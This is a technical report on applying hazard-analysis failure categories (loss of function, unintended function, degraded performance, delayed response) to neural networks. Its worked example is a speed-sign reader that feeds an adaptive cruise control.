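# Hazard analysis for neural networks: loss of function, unintended function, degraded performance and delayed response

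## What hazard analysis is and where its failure categories come from

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering in which analysts work out how a system could injure people or damage property, preferably before anyone builds it. Engineers use it on aircraft, chemical plants, railways and cars. They usually record the results in a worksheet, where each row describes one way one function could go wrong, its effects and possible causes, anything that would detect or contain the problem, and any design changes the analysts recommend.

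Later safety work depends on that worksheet. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places hazard analysis first, before engineers rate the risks, devise safeguards, write safety requirements, build, test and monitor. If nobody records a hazard, engineers will guard against it only by luck. For each function, analysts therefore ask what happens if the system does nothing, acts when it should not, acts badly or acts late.

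Engineers developed these questions for machinery and for programs that people write line by line. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, now perform safety-related tasks such as recognising road signs. The questions still apply to these networks, but fit them less well.

### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

Pumfrey (1999) complained in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that the key terms vary between industries, between standards within one industry, and between Europe and the United States. The definitions in this report stay close to the British defence standard that Pumfrey adopted. A fault is a defect in hardware, code, data or training that can cause a failure. A failure is an output that differs from what the function must deliver. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, and harm is injury or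 damage. Risk combines the likelihood of an accident with its consequences.

A crack in a car's brake hose is a fault, and it may have no effect for months. If the driver then presses the pedal hard, fluid escapes and no braking force reaches the wheels, which is a failure. If this happens as the car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, the car's inability to slow down is a hazard. The hazard leads to harm if the car hits someone, but the junction may be empty. Had the hose given way while the car stood in a garage, the same failure would have created almost no hazard. Engineers can intervene at any point in this chain, by inspecting hoses, fitting a second brake circuit, or designing the front of the car to injure pedestrians less severely.

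Which term applies also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places another term, error, between fault and failure. An error is the part of a system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. When a component fails, the larger system contains an error, and redundancy may prevent that error from causing the larger system to fail. For example, if a neural network that reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control misreads a sign, the network has failed but the car has not yet failed. The driver might override the cruise control, or a digital map might contradict the reading. Whether a hazard follows depends on the car, the road and the traffic, so a hazard analysis cannot be completed by studying the network alone.

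### Four lists of ways to fail

Functional failure analysis, which Pumfrey describes as very widely applied in aerospace, has the shortest list of failure categories, with three entries. The analyst lists a system's functions and supposes, for each one, that the system does not provide it, provides it when it is not required, or provides it incorrectly. For a brake, these failures are no braking when the driver presses the pedal, braking that nobody commanded, and incorrect braking, for example braking that is too weak or stronger on one side than the other. The analyst then traces the effects of each failure up to the whole vehicle and records what the designers should change. The method needs only a description of what the system is for, so a team can start before choosing any components.

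In Pumfrey's worked example, a sensor sends a car's speed to the engine controller and an automatic gearbox. If the engine controller receives no speed figure, very little happens, because it uses the figure only in secondary calculations and cross-checks. If the gearbox receives none, gear changes become late and inaccurate, and the worksheet calls for a warning light and for detection, perhaps by comparison with engine speed and load. The row for "provided when not required" reads "not applicable", because both controllers fetch the figure when they need it. Depending on its size, an inaccuracy in the gearbox's figure may be impossible to detect, which makes it worse in that respect than a missing figure. The analyst has to fill in a separate row for each destination, because the same sensor failure can be trivial at one and potentially hazardous at another.

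The weakest category is "provided incorrectly", which Pumfrey calls an awkward catch-all because it covers wrong timing, incompleteness, asymmetry and unwanted side effects. Much of what could go wrong with a sign-reading network would fall into it, so it would do little to help analysts identify specific failures.

SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, is Pumfrey's more detailed method for computer systems. It derives from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in the mid-1960s. A HAZOP team works through the design of a plant and applies guide words, standard prompts that each suggest a deviation, to properties such as flow and pressure. A SHARD analyst applies guide words to flows of information instead. Each transfer is supposed to deliver a certain value at a certain time, and five guide words cover the ways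 that can go wrong. Omission means the information never arrives, and commission means it arrives when nothing called for it. Early and late mean it arrives too soon or too late, either by the clock or relative to other events. Value means the content is wrong.

These guide words overlap, and Pumfrey gives rules for the border cases. Most embedded computers work in fixed cycles. A message that arrives late but within its cycle counts as late, while one that arrives in the next cycle counts as both an omission in the cycle that needed it and a commission in the cycle when it arrives. A data record with one field missing could be a partial omission or a wrong value, and Pumfrey accepts either if the analysts treat similar cases alike. Failures can also change type as they pass from one program to another. If one program stops updating a data store, the next may keep reading the old entry, so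 the omission becomes a wrong value.

The evidence that such prompting finds new hazards is encouraging but limited. In the largest team trial, five people applied an early version of the guide words to an aircraft subsystem that already had a complete hazard analysis. In two days they examined seven information flows, and in these they confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis did not describe. The trial covered only one system and had no control group, and Pumfrey saw no compelling sign that the team had been more thorough than one or two analysts working alone would have been.

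Avižienis and colleagues based their classification on research into fault-tolerant computing. They divide failures first by content and timing: the information can be wrong, it can come too early or too late, or both. When both go wrong, the result is either a halt, in which the output freezes or stops, or an erratic failure, in which the system keeps producing output that makes no sense. They also classify failures in other ways, including by whether the system signals them to the user. For neural networks, whether a failure is signalled deserves at least as much attention as whether it affects content or timing. A system can easily signal that a camera is dead, but a wrong speed limit is harder to signal because it has the same form as a right one. Pumfrey's first draft of SHARD split wrong values similarly, into coarse errors that a receiver can detect and subtle errors that it cannot.

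The car industry has its own list, which belongs to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method for recording each failure with its effects, causes and controls. AIAG (2019), the American industry group, describes FMEA as the most commonly used risk analysis method in the automotive industry. In that year AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their separate manuals into one handbook. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, reproduce its seven failure modes:

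- no function (the system is inoperable or fails suddenly)
- partial function (a loss of performance)
- degraded function (a loss of performance over time)
- intermittent function (operation starts and stops at random)
- unintended function (operation without a command, or at the wrong time)
- exceeding function (operation above the acceptable threshold)
- delayed function (operation after the intended interval)

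Exceeding and delayed function were new in 2019. The handbook does not present the list as complete, and Campean and colleagues propose extending it for systems that contain AI. They also pass on a useful rule that engineers should measure a failure in the same unit as the function. If a brake must deliver a certain force within a certain time, the failure is too little force or too much time, and "brake malfunction" is too vague to enter in the worksheet.

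Four categories cover most of the ways a system's function can fail. Loss of function means the system does not deliver a required output at all. Unintended function means it delivers an output that the situation did not call for. Degraded performance means it still delivers the function but below the required quality, often getting worse over time. Delayed response means the output arrives later than the system needs it.

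| Category | Functional failure analysis | SHARD | Avižienis and colleagues | AIAG and VDA handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Not provided | Omission | Halt, including silence | No function; intermittent function, during the gaps |
| Unintended function | Provided when not required | Commission; early | Erratic failure; early timing failure | Unintended function |
| Degraded performance | Provided incorrectly (quality) | Value | Content failure | Partial, degraded and exceeding function |
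| Delayed response | Provided incorrectly (timing) | Late | Late timing failure | Delayed function |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Early outputs come under unintended function because the handbook's description of that mode includes operation at the wrong time. Commission has no exact equivalent among the content and timing failures, and erratic failure is the closest match. Pumfrey, who started from a similar academic classification, had to add commission to it.

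A single wrong value is the hardest failure to fit into these categories. A brake that delivers half its force is plainly degraded, but a network that outputs 80 in front of a 30 speed-limit sign has failed differently. Its error could equally be described as losing the correct reading or as producing an unintended one. Pumfrey's rule for borderline cases, which is to choose one category and put every similar case in it, is sensible here too.

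### Behaviour that comes from data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour is encoded in a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the overall structure and then train the network. They usually give it examples labelled with the right answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. For a network that reads speed limit signs, the examples are photographs labelled with the speed limit, and nobody writes a rule that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. After training, engineers run the network on new images, a step called inference, and hope that what it learned from the photographs also works on these.

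A trained neural network may have learned to rely on the wrong feature. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as evidence for bears. The program ran exactly as its weights specified, so a technician checking it for malfunctions would have found none.

The first difficulty in applying the worksheet to a neural network is that defining a failure requires a statement of what the function has to deliver. Engineers can write that statement for a brake, but they largely cannot for a network that recognises cars in images, because no one knows how to specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car. The training data serve as the specification instead, and the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety between the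 examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies add that smoothness is hard to achieve for some learning methods.

Avižienis and colleagues partly solve this problem by judging failure against the function itself, so that a system can satisfy every written requirement and still fail. An analyst can then call a misread sign a failure even though no document mentions that particular sign, half hidden by a branch. They acknowledge that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise some of them only from their consequences. There is little to dispute about a readable speed limit, but two competent engineers may well disagree about the correct output for a sign that applies only to the exit lane, or only to lorries in the rain.

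Networks also make mistakes when nothing has broken. The National Academies say that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers must take that into account. Suppose a network reads 999 of every 1,000 signs correctly. A fleet of cars that together pass a million signs a day will misread about a thousand of them, even with all its hardware and code in working order. For each failure in a traditional worksheet, the analyst looks for a defect to list as the cause, but these misreadings may have no defect that someone could repair to stop them.

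One response is to limit how often mistakes may occur and how serious they may be, rather than try to prevent each one. Avižienis and colleagues already had a term for exceeding such a limit, dependability failure. It occurs when service failures, which are single deviations from correct service, become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A misread sign is a service failure. To judge whether the sign reader as a whole is dependable enough, somebody has to set the number that counts as acceptable.

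A single number will mislead, however, because the errors depend on the input. Some hardware failures are roughly random, so any one of a thousand identical relays might stick and the manufacturer can quote a rate, but a network's mistakes cluster on certain kinds of input. The National Academies show stop signs photographed in ordinary and in harsh conditions, and expect a network trained on the ordinary pictures to have difficulty with the others. Training also tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. An average rate of one error in 1,000 signs could mean one in 10,000 on clear days and one in 20 in heavy snow.

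Clustering also undermines some standard remedies. Trying again with the next camera frame does not help if it shows the same snow. Adding a second copy of the same network does not help either, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same image. Pumfrey notes that many safety methods assume components fail independently, and that engineers need separate techniques to find cases where they do not.

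Mistakes in ordinary software can also lie dormant until a particular input activates them, as Avižienis and colleagues describe. But a programmer who finds the faulty line can correct it and explain why the failure will not recur. When a neural network misreads a sign, there is no such line to correct, and retraining the network on more snowy pictures also changes its answers on other pictures.

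### Three standards for road vehicles

The car industry divides this subject among three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, the oldest of them, ISO 26262, addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but not the systems' nominal performance. It therefore covers a short circuit in the sign reader's computer, but not a misreading by a computer that is working correctly. The current second edition replaced the 2011 series in 2018 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). ISO is preparing a successor and sent the draft of Part 8 out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

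ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that are hazardous even though nothing has broken. It explicitly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 handles. The 2022 first edition remains current, but ISO has marked it for revision and began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

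ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, specifically addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. It treats malfunctions by extending ISO 26262 and insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. The first edition, from December 2024, is current but due for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full standard in several parts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and concepts and *Part 2* on general requirements.

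Although the three fit together on paper, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that they remain largely isolated in practice and that engineers have little guidance on combining them. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a chapter on the safety analysis of AI systems, but ISO places hazard analysis itself outside the document's scope and leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

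## Defining the network's function and limits

Before analysts can ask how a network might fail, somebody has to write down what it must deliver. The definition takes six steps:

1. Draw a boundary around the network and note what enters and leaves.
2. List every output with its unit, or with its permitted values.
3. State the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the network has to work.
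4. Fix a tolerance for each output, meaning how far it may stray from the right answer before it counts as a failure.
5. Fix a deadline, including the event that starts the clock.
6. Choose the period over which to judge the output, which could be one image or a year of driving.

Mistakes in defining the network's function and limits undermine the rest of the hazard analysis. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes HAZOP as an efficient method whose results become questionable when the boundary of the study is too vast or poorly defined.

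### A camera, a network and a cruise control

The running example comes from Campean and colleagues, who analysed an adaptive cruise control that changes the car's speed to match the signs it passes. A camera captures images of the scene ahead. A neural network finds and classifies the signs in them, and tracking software follows each sign from image to image. The cruise control receives the speed limit and the distance to where it starts to apply, which is normally the sign itself. It then uses the engine, gearbox and brakes to reach the new speed. Drivers of cars with this feature had complained that their cars braked harshly for wrongly low limits and were left speeding after missing signs.

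The boundary here includes the network and the tracking software, but not the camera. Campean and colleagues follow the AIAG and VDA handbook in treating a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function. Analysts therefore record a blurred image in the camera's rows of the worksheet, which keeps them from recording the same problem twice. But this rule would not assign a failure to read a sign half covered in snow to any function, because the camera's image of the sign is accurate. Campean and colleagues recommend separately analysing such outside disturbances, which quality engineers call noise factors. For the sign reader, the safest choice is to assign the network any failure on an image that accurately shows the road, however bad the weather.

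The definition should describe the job, not the particular network that does it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the job as a function T that assigns the right answer T(x) to every input x. The network is another function, C, meant to approximate T. A misperception is any case where C(x) differs from T(x). If the hazard analysis worksheet describes T, engineers can keep most of the worksheet when they retrain C, which they may do every few months.

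The speed limit output is categorical, because it can only take one of the values on the country's signs, while the distance output is continuous and measured in metres. Engineers also have to measure processing time, because it determines whether the outputs arrive on time.

### Crossing content with timing

Campean and colleagues argue that the type of variable determines which of the handbook's seven failure modes can apply. A distance can exceed its correct value (exceeding function) or gradually drift from it (degraded function). They say neither can happen to a categorical output, because a network that should report 50 reports either 50 or a different category. They classify all such errors as partial function.

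For these outputs they then cross content, which can be correct, incorrect or absent, with timing. Written out in full, their grid looks like this:

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

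The abbreviation EF in the original figure is easy to misread. It stands for "exceeding function" in the paper's list of the handbook's modes, but in the grid it has to mean "early function", since exceeding function does not apply to categorical outputs and the accompanying text discusses early delivery.

They added "early function" to the handbook's list. Without it, engineers could class a correct value that arrives too soon as unintended function or, if the output is continuous, as intermittent function, and two teams might well choose differently. A separate entry also prompts engineers to consider early outputs. If the sign reader reports a speed limit early, it does no harm as long as the distance is right, because the cruise control can use it to time the change. If the distance is missing, the car may slow down for a village that is still 200 metres away.

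Late outputs are harder to classify. Campean and colleagues call a late but correct value intermittent function if the system can compensate for the delay and no function if the delay is significant. Avižienis and colleagues had suggested grading delays by their consequences. Campean and colleagues object that this makes engineers judge failures and effects at the same time, which can bias the judgement of effects. They sensibly want the specification to state a target time and grades of lateness in advance. Oddly, their grid omits the handbook's "delayed function", which describes a late speed limit better than either of the labels they chose. They do use the term in their case study, where processing time indicates delayed or early function.

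Treating a speed limit as a pure category also discards the order of the values. For a driver, misreading a 30 sign as 20 is different from misreading it as 120. A limit that is too low can cause sudden braking, and one that is too high can cause speeding, so a wrong limit needs at least two rows in the worksheet even though the grid has one cell for it.

Campean and colleagues analyse the two outputs separately because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong. They add that analysts must account for any correlation. The outputs will usually be correlated, because both come from the same images and a network that fails to detect a sign will report neither.

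They conclude that the categories "worked well" in the case study. The case study was their own example, which they analysed as a black box before anyone had chosen a design, and they did not compare the results with those from another team or another list. The categories are useful for sorting failures consistently, but nobody has yet shown that they help engineers find more failures.

### Limits for the sign reader

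For speed-limit signs, analysts can take many of the numbers from the law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets requirements for intelligent speed assistance, a system that shows the driver the current limit and warns of speeding or restricts the car's speed. Manufacturers may use cameras, digital maps or both, so the requirements apply to the whole system and not to a network alone.

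The regulation already defines an operating domain. Signs must have the standard design, size and position, with no significant damage and nothing covering them. The system must have an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second, at any speed the car can drive, by day or night. The domain excludes blinding sunlight and any fog, heavy rain or snow that affects the visibility of signs. Within the domain, the system must determine the speed limit no later than 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign.

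Recognising a speed limit two seconds after passing the sign may be soon enough to inform a driver, but it is too late for a cruise control that should have the car at the new speed when it reaches the sign. Slowing from speed v₁ to speed v₂ at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared therefore takes about 75 metres. A car still travelling at 80 km/h two seconds after the sign would already be 44 metres past it.

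The same formula gives a tolerance for the distance. If the network overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the car starts to brake 5 metres late and passes the sign at about 52.5 km/h. If the error is 20 metres, the car passes the sign at about 59 km/h. An analyst might accept the 5-metre error but not the 20-metre one.

The analyst can use those figures to fill in the first part of the worksheet. Numbers marked "e.g." are illustrative, and the others come from the European rules.

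| Function | Output | Tolerance | Deadline | Judged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1. Read one image | A limit in km/h, or "no sign" | Exact match | Before the next image, e.g. within 33 milliseconds | One image |
| F2. Report the limit | A legal limit in km/h, or "unknown" | Exact match | E.g. 75 metres before the sign; missing if absent 2.0 seconds after it | One sign |
| F3. Report the distance | Metres to the sign | E.g. 5 metres either way | With the limit | One sign |
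| F4. Stay accurate | Share of limits reported correctly | At least 90% of distance driven and 80% on each type of road; e.g. 95% of limit changes | Not applicable | E.g. each month, for 14 years |

F2 has the graded deadline that Campean and colleagues ask for. A correct limit is on time if it arrives 75 metres before the sign, late if it arrives 20 metres before, and missed if it has not arrived two seconds after the sign. A fuller worksheet would vary the 75 metres with the car's speed and the size of the change in the limit.

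The 14 years in F4 come from a European Commission requirement that continues after the approval test. Manufacturers must maintain the reliability of the system for at least 14 years after they build the car. The test is a drive of about 400 kilometres, with at least a quarter of the route on each of three types of road and at least 15% in darkness.

### One image, one sign, one year

F1, F2 and F4 all concern the same network reading the same signs, yet each can fail while the others succeed.

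Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second and sees a sign for the one second that the European rules assume. The network reads 50 in 29 images and 80 in the other, and the tracking software uses the majority reading. F1 has failed once, but F2 has not, because the cruise control receives the correct limit of 50.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a more dangerous case, in which a car approaches another that has stopped ahead. The tracking software keeps track of a detected car through several images in which the network fails to detect it, so eight consecutive misses may have no effect. The software loses track of the car after nine, and according to a physics calculation, five more misses, or fourteen in total, lead to a crash.

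The chance of a long run of misses depends on whether the misses are independent. If a network misses a car in 10% of images and each miss is independent of the last, the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Salay and colleagues consider a network that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain causes the errors, they think it reasonable to treat each one as independent. If the car's reflective paint causes them, the errors will continue because the paint will still be there in the next image. In that case, a run of nine could be almost as common as a single error. Engineers can therefore infer little from a network's accuracy per image about how often it will miss a sign in every image that shows it.

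A network might report 97% of speed limit changes correctly in January and 93% in December. Because it also misread some signs in January, no single mistake in December looks unusual, and someone has to count the mistakes to notice that F4 has fallen below its minimum of 95%. Conversely, a car can miss the sign at the entrance to a village and drive through at 80 km/h in a month when F4 is comfortably met. One misread image, one missed sign and a year of worsening accuracy are failures of three functions, with different effects and remedies.

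The choice of measure also matters. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The European rules use the share of the distance for which the system has the right speed limit. Thatcham also measured how often the system had the right limit after the limit changed.

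| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst of the three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The worst car, which Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies as an MG ZS, showed the wrong limit after about one change in four, but its score by distance was still just above the European minimum of 90%. The two figures probably differ because the mistakes did not last long. If every mistake began at a change of limit, the car was wrong after 25.7% of changes but for only 8.7% of the distance, so the average mistake lasted for about a third of the average distance between changes. Long stretches of motorway with one constant limit also raise the score by distance. Slow responses do not explain the difference, since Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds.

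Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the regulation "doesn't properly reflect what a real customer will accept". Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. For a cruise control, counting by change is clearly better, because the car brakes or accelerates when the limit changes. This is why F4 in the worksheet has a minimum for both.

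### Rewording the guide words

Once the functions have defined limits, the analyst can say what each failure category means for them. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* points out that there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. A recent medical project is a good example to follow.

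*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Some patients lack the upper-body strength to hold the position themselves, and staff cannot support them during the exposure because of the radiation. Thermal cameras track the patient's posture, which the robot uses to plan its arm movements.

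The team used the five SHARD guide words, which Pumfrey had defined for information passing between parts of a computer system. A robot that pushes too hard does not fit that definition, so before starting the analysis they rewrote each guide word in terms of a "robotic service", which could be sensing, deciding or moving:

| Guide word | Original meaning | Reworded for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No communication takes place | The robot does not act when required, for example because it does not detect a request |
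| Commission | An unexpected communication takes place | The robot acts without a valid trigger |
| Early | Communication comes sooner than intended | The robot responds before a condition is met, or interrupts the patient |
| Late | Communication comes later than intended | Help arrives after a delay that affects the task |
| Value | The data are wrong | The data or the physical output are wrong, for example through excessive force |

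They then drew the whole procedure as a diagram of actions and decisions, with help from radiographers and people with limited mobility. They applied the guide words to every step and noted where one did not apply. "Early" and "late" often did not apply to purely logical decisions, such as whether a planned movement is valid, because a decision made at the wrong moment shows up as a wrong or missing decision. But they kept "late" for the check that looks for faults while the arms are moving, and rated a late check a high hazard because the arms keep moving until the robot detects the fault. An analyst should therefore try every guide word on every function before ruling any out.

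The exercise also improved the limits. The first specification required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in less than one second. Taken literally, that might mean moving an arm before the patient was ready, so the revised requirement measures the response time from the moment all the safety conditions are met. The robot also had to help patients hold a posture to within 5 millimetres, and the team added that it must first confirm that the posture has been stable for a minimum time. No hospital uses the robot yet, so the analysis relies on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion. It shows how to adapt the definitions but doesn't establish that the robot is safe.

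One of their choices differs from that of Campean and colleagues. When the robot mistakes one posture for another, Stefanakos and colleagues file the mistake under commission, and they reserve "value" for wrong measurements such as angles and heights. Campean and colleagues would call the mistaken posture a partial function. For the sign reader, the medical team's choice works better. A wrong speed limit is not a weaker version of the right one, and it makes the car do something that no sign called for. The worksheet therefore treats a wrong limit as an unintended function, and a wrong distance as degraded performance. With that settled, the four categories mean the following for the sign reader:

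| Category | Meaning for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Loss of function | The car passes a sign that applies to it, and no limit or no distance has arrived 2.0 seconds later |
| Unintended function | The network reports a limit that no applicable sign shows, whether it misread a real sign or there was no sign |
| Degraded performance | The distance is wrong by more than its tolerance, or the share of correct limits falls below its minimum |
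| Delayed response | The right limit arrives after its deadline but no more than 2.0 seconds after the sign |

Each failure then gets its own row. The columns that Stefanakos and colleagues used need little change for the sign reader: function, category, deviation, possible causes, effects, means of detecting or containing the deviation, recommended design change, and hazard level.

### When no full specification can be written

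"Exact match" in the worksheet requires someone to know the correct speed limit. The limit is obvious for a clean 50 sign on an empty road, but some signs would puzzle a human driver too. Engineers can define much of the function even without a full specification.

One approach is to agree on the correct outputs in advance. The European Commission publishes a catalogue of speed-limit signs for each member state, with the response it expects from the system. In the road test, an output counts as correct if it matches either that response or the limit that actually applies. Some limits depend on conditions the system may have no information about, such as the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. In these cases, the system is allowed to assume the most common condition. These conventions make testing possible, but an output that counts as correct can still be unsuitable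 for cruise control. For example, a driver towing a trailer could receive a limit that is too high. The regulation also treats a sign as applicable if it applies to at least one lane of the carriageway, which may not be the lane the car is in.

Engineers can also define the network's function by working backwards from what the vehicle needs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out safety requirements for an automatic pedestrian braking system without attempting to define a pedestrian. The network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away, a threshold the developers checked against braking distances at different speeds. This requirement addresses missed pedestrians. To address unnecessary braking, the network must also reject false detections whose input does not resemble the training data.

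It can be easier to list intolerable mistakes than to define correct answers. Salay and colleagues give the example of failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres of the car. They measure a network by how often it makes such hazardous mistakes and ignore harmless ones. For the sign reader, the list might include reporting a speed limit more than 20 km/h too high in a built-up area. Testers still need reliably labelled images to count these mistakes, and the list will not cover outputs that are accurate yet hazardous.

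Some mistakes can be recognised without a label. All three cars that Thatcham tested displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Awan quotes Al-Ani's recommendation that manufacturers filter out readings outside the limits each country recognises, and F2 in the worksheet therefore permits only legal limits. The filter is simple to implement and would have caught these readings, but it would not catch a 30 that the network reads as 80.

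Some situations will be unforeseen or fall outside the operating domain. If the specification leaves heavy snow out of the domain, the network need not be tested in it, but people will still drive in snow. The specification should therefore state what the network must do when it cannot give a reliable answer, even if nobody can specify the right answer. F2 includes "unknown" among its permitted outputs for this reason. The European rules require a system with no speed limit available to tell the driver so with a dedicated signal, and to put a question mark beside any assumed limit it shows. A cruise control needs an equivalent instruction, perhaps to hold its speed and ask the driver to take over. Recognising when to answer "unknown" is also a function that can fail, so the analyst should give it its own row in the worksheet.

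## Loss of function: missing outputs and missed objects

A speed limit can fail to reach the cruise control in four ways. An analyst should list them separately because they look different from the outside and need different safeguards.

| Case | What happens | What the cruise control receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped output | The network or its computer crashes, hangs or loses power | Nothing, or an old message repeated |
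| Silent omission | The network runs normally but misses the sign | "No sign" |
| Abstention | The network finds the sign but declines to read it | "Unknown" |
| Monitor rejection | The network reads the sign, but a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs in use, blocks the reading | "Unknown", or a reading marked invalid |

A stopped output is the easiest to notice. If a message should arrive every 33 milliseconds and none does, something has plainly gone wrong.

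A silent omission is much harder to notice, because the message still arrives on time and "no sign" is a valid output, usually the correct one. Suppose a car passes one speed-limit sign a minute and each sign is in the camera's view for one second. "No sign" is then correct for 59 of every 60 images, so a network that always output "no sign" would be 98% accurate while missing every sign. When the network misses a sign, the cruise control keeps the last limit it received, so the car can pass a 50 km/h sign at 80 km/h.

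A network that classifies speed-limit signs typically computes a score for each possible limit and reports the limit with the highest score. Engineers can deliberately make it abstain by adding a rule that it outputs "unknown" if the highest score is below a threshold. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, expect such classifiers to be useful for inputs outside the range in which a network is competent.

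The threshold reduces wrong answers but increases missing ones. In an invented example, a network without a threshold reads 990 of 1,000 signs correctly and 10 wrongly. With a strict threshold, it reads 950 correctly and 2 wrongly, and leaves 48 unanswered. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after an "unknown". A cruise control can alert its driver to take over, but a language model that refuses a command to stop a robot leaves the robot moving. A threshold also doesn't prevent silent omissions, because the network has to find a sign before it can score the digits.

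An "unknown" output from the sign reader is a loss of function if the sign was readable and inside the operating domain. If snow covered the sign, the specification permits this output and the sign reader has not failed. The analyst should still record the case, because the cruise control receives no speed limit either way. The cruise control may receive the same input whether the monitor rejected a reading or the sign reader abstained, so the car's log should record which component withheld the reading.

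### Is a missed sign an error or a failure?

Kaindl and Kramer distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, which is a "complete termination" of the component's ability to perform its function. Under these definitions, a computer crash would be a failure, while a network missing a sign would be an error.

Kaindl and Kramer propose that engineers estimate the probability of errors through controlled experiments, then calculate an upper bound on the error rate for new inputs. If the bound is too high, the engineers retrain the network with more data and repeat the process. Once the bound is low enough, they use it in the hazard analysis alongside the probability of hardware failure. The method is untested, and Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds available for deep networks in 2020 were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error.

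The distinction between an error and a failure works fairly well when the misses are scattered, but less well when a network reads every painted sign and always misses the electronic ones above motorways. If 2% of signs are electronic, these misses give the network an error rate of 2%. It can still perform its function, so by this definition it has not failed. But on a motorway with only electronic signs, it cannot read any speed limit. The same behaviour is an error if the function is "read signs" and a failure if the function is "read electronic signs". Even in the second case, no ability has strictly terminated, because the network could never read electronic signs.

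Kaindl and Kramer's partial answer is to give each context its own probability, much as hardware fails at different rates at different temperatures. That would solve the problem for electronic signs, but only if someone had identified them as a separate context.

Other engineers make this distinction differently. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They count missing an object as a failure and use "error" for inaccuracies, such as a position that is slightly off. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, would count both as service failures.

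The BMW team's usage is better for hazard analysis. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brakes receive no warning, just as if the computer had failed. The worksheet should therefore list both failures as loss of function. Kaindl and Kramer's distinction is still useful in the column for causes, because replacing the computer will not fix a network that fails to detect some objects.

### Ten misses in a row

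A long run of misses is far more likely when the misses are not independent. If a network has a 10% chance of missing a sign in each of ten images, the probability that it misses the sign in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, when the misses are independent, and 1 in 10 when they are fully dependent.

A mixture is more realistic:

| Pattern of misses | Missed in one image | Missed in all ten |
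|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of signs always missed; about 9.1% independent misses for the rest | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% of signs always missed; no misses for the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The result depends almost entirely on the share of signs that the network always misses. Testers should therefore count the signs that the network misses in every image, as well as the images with a missed sign.

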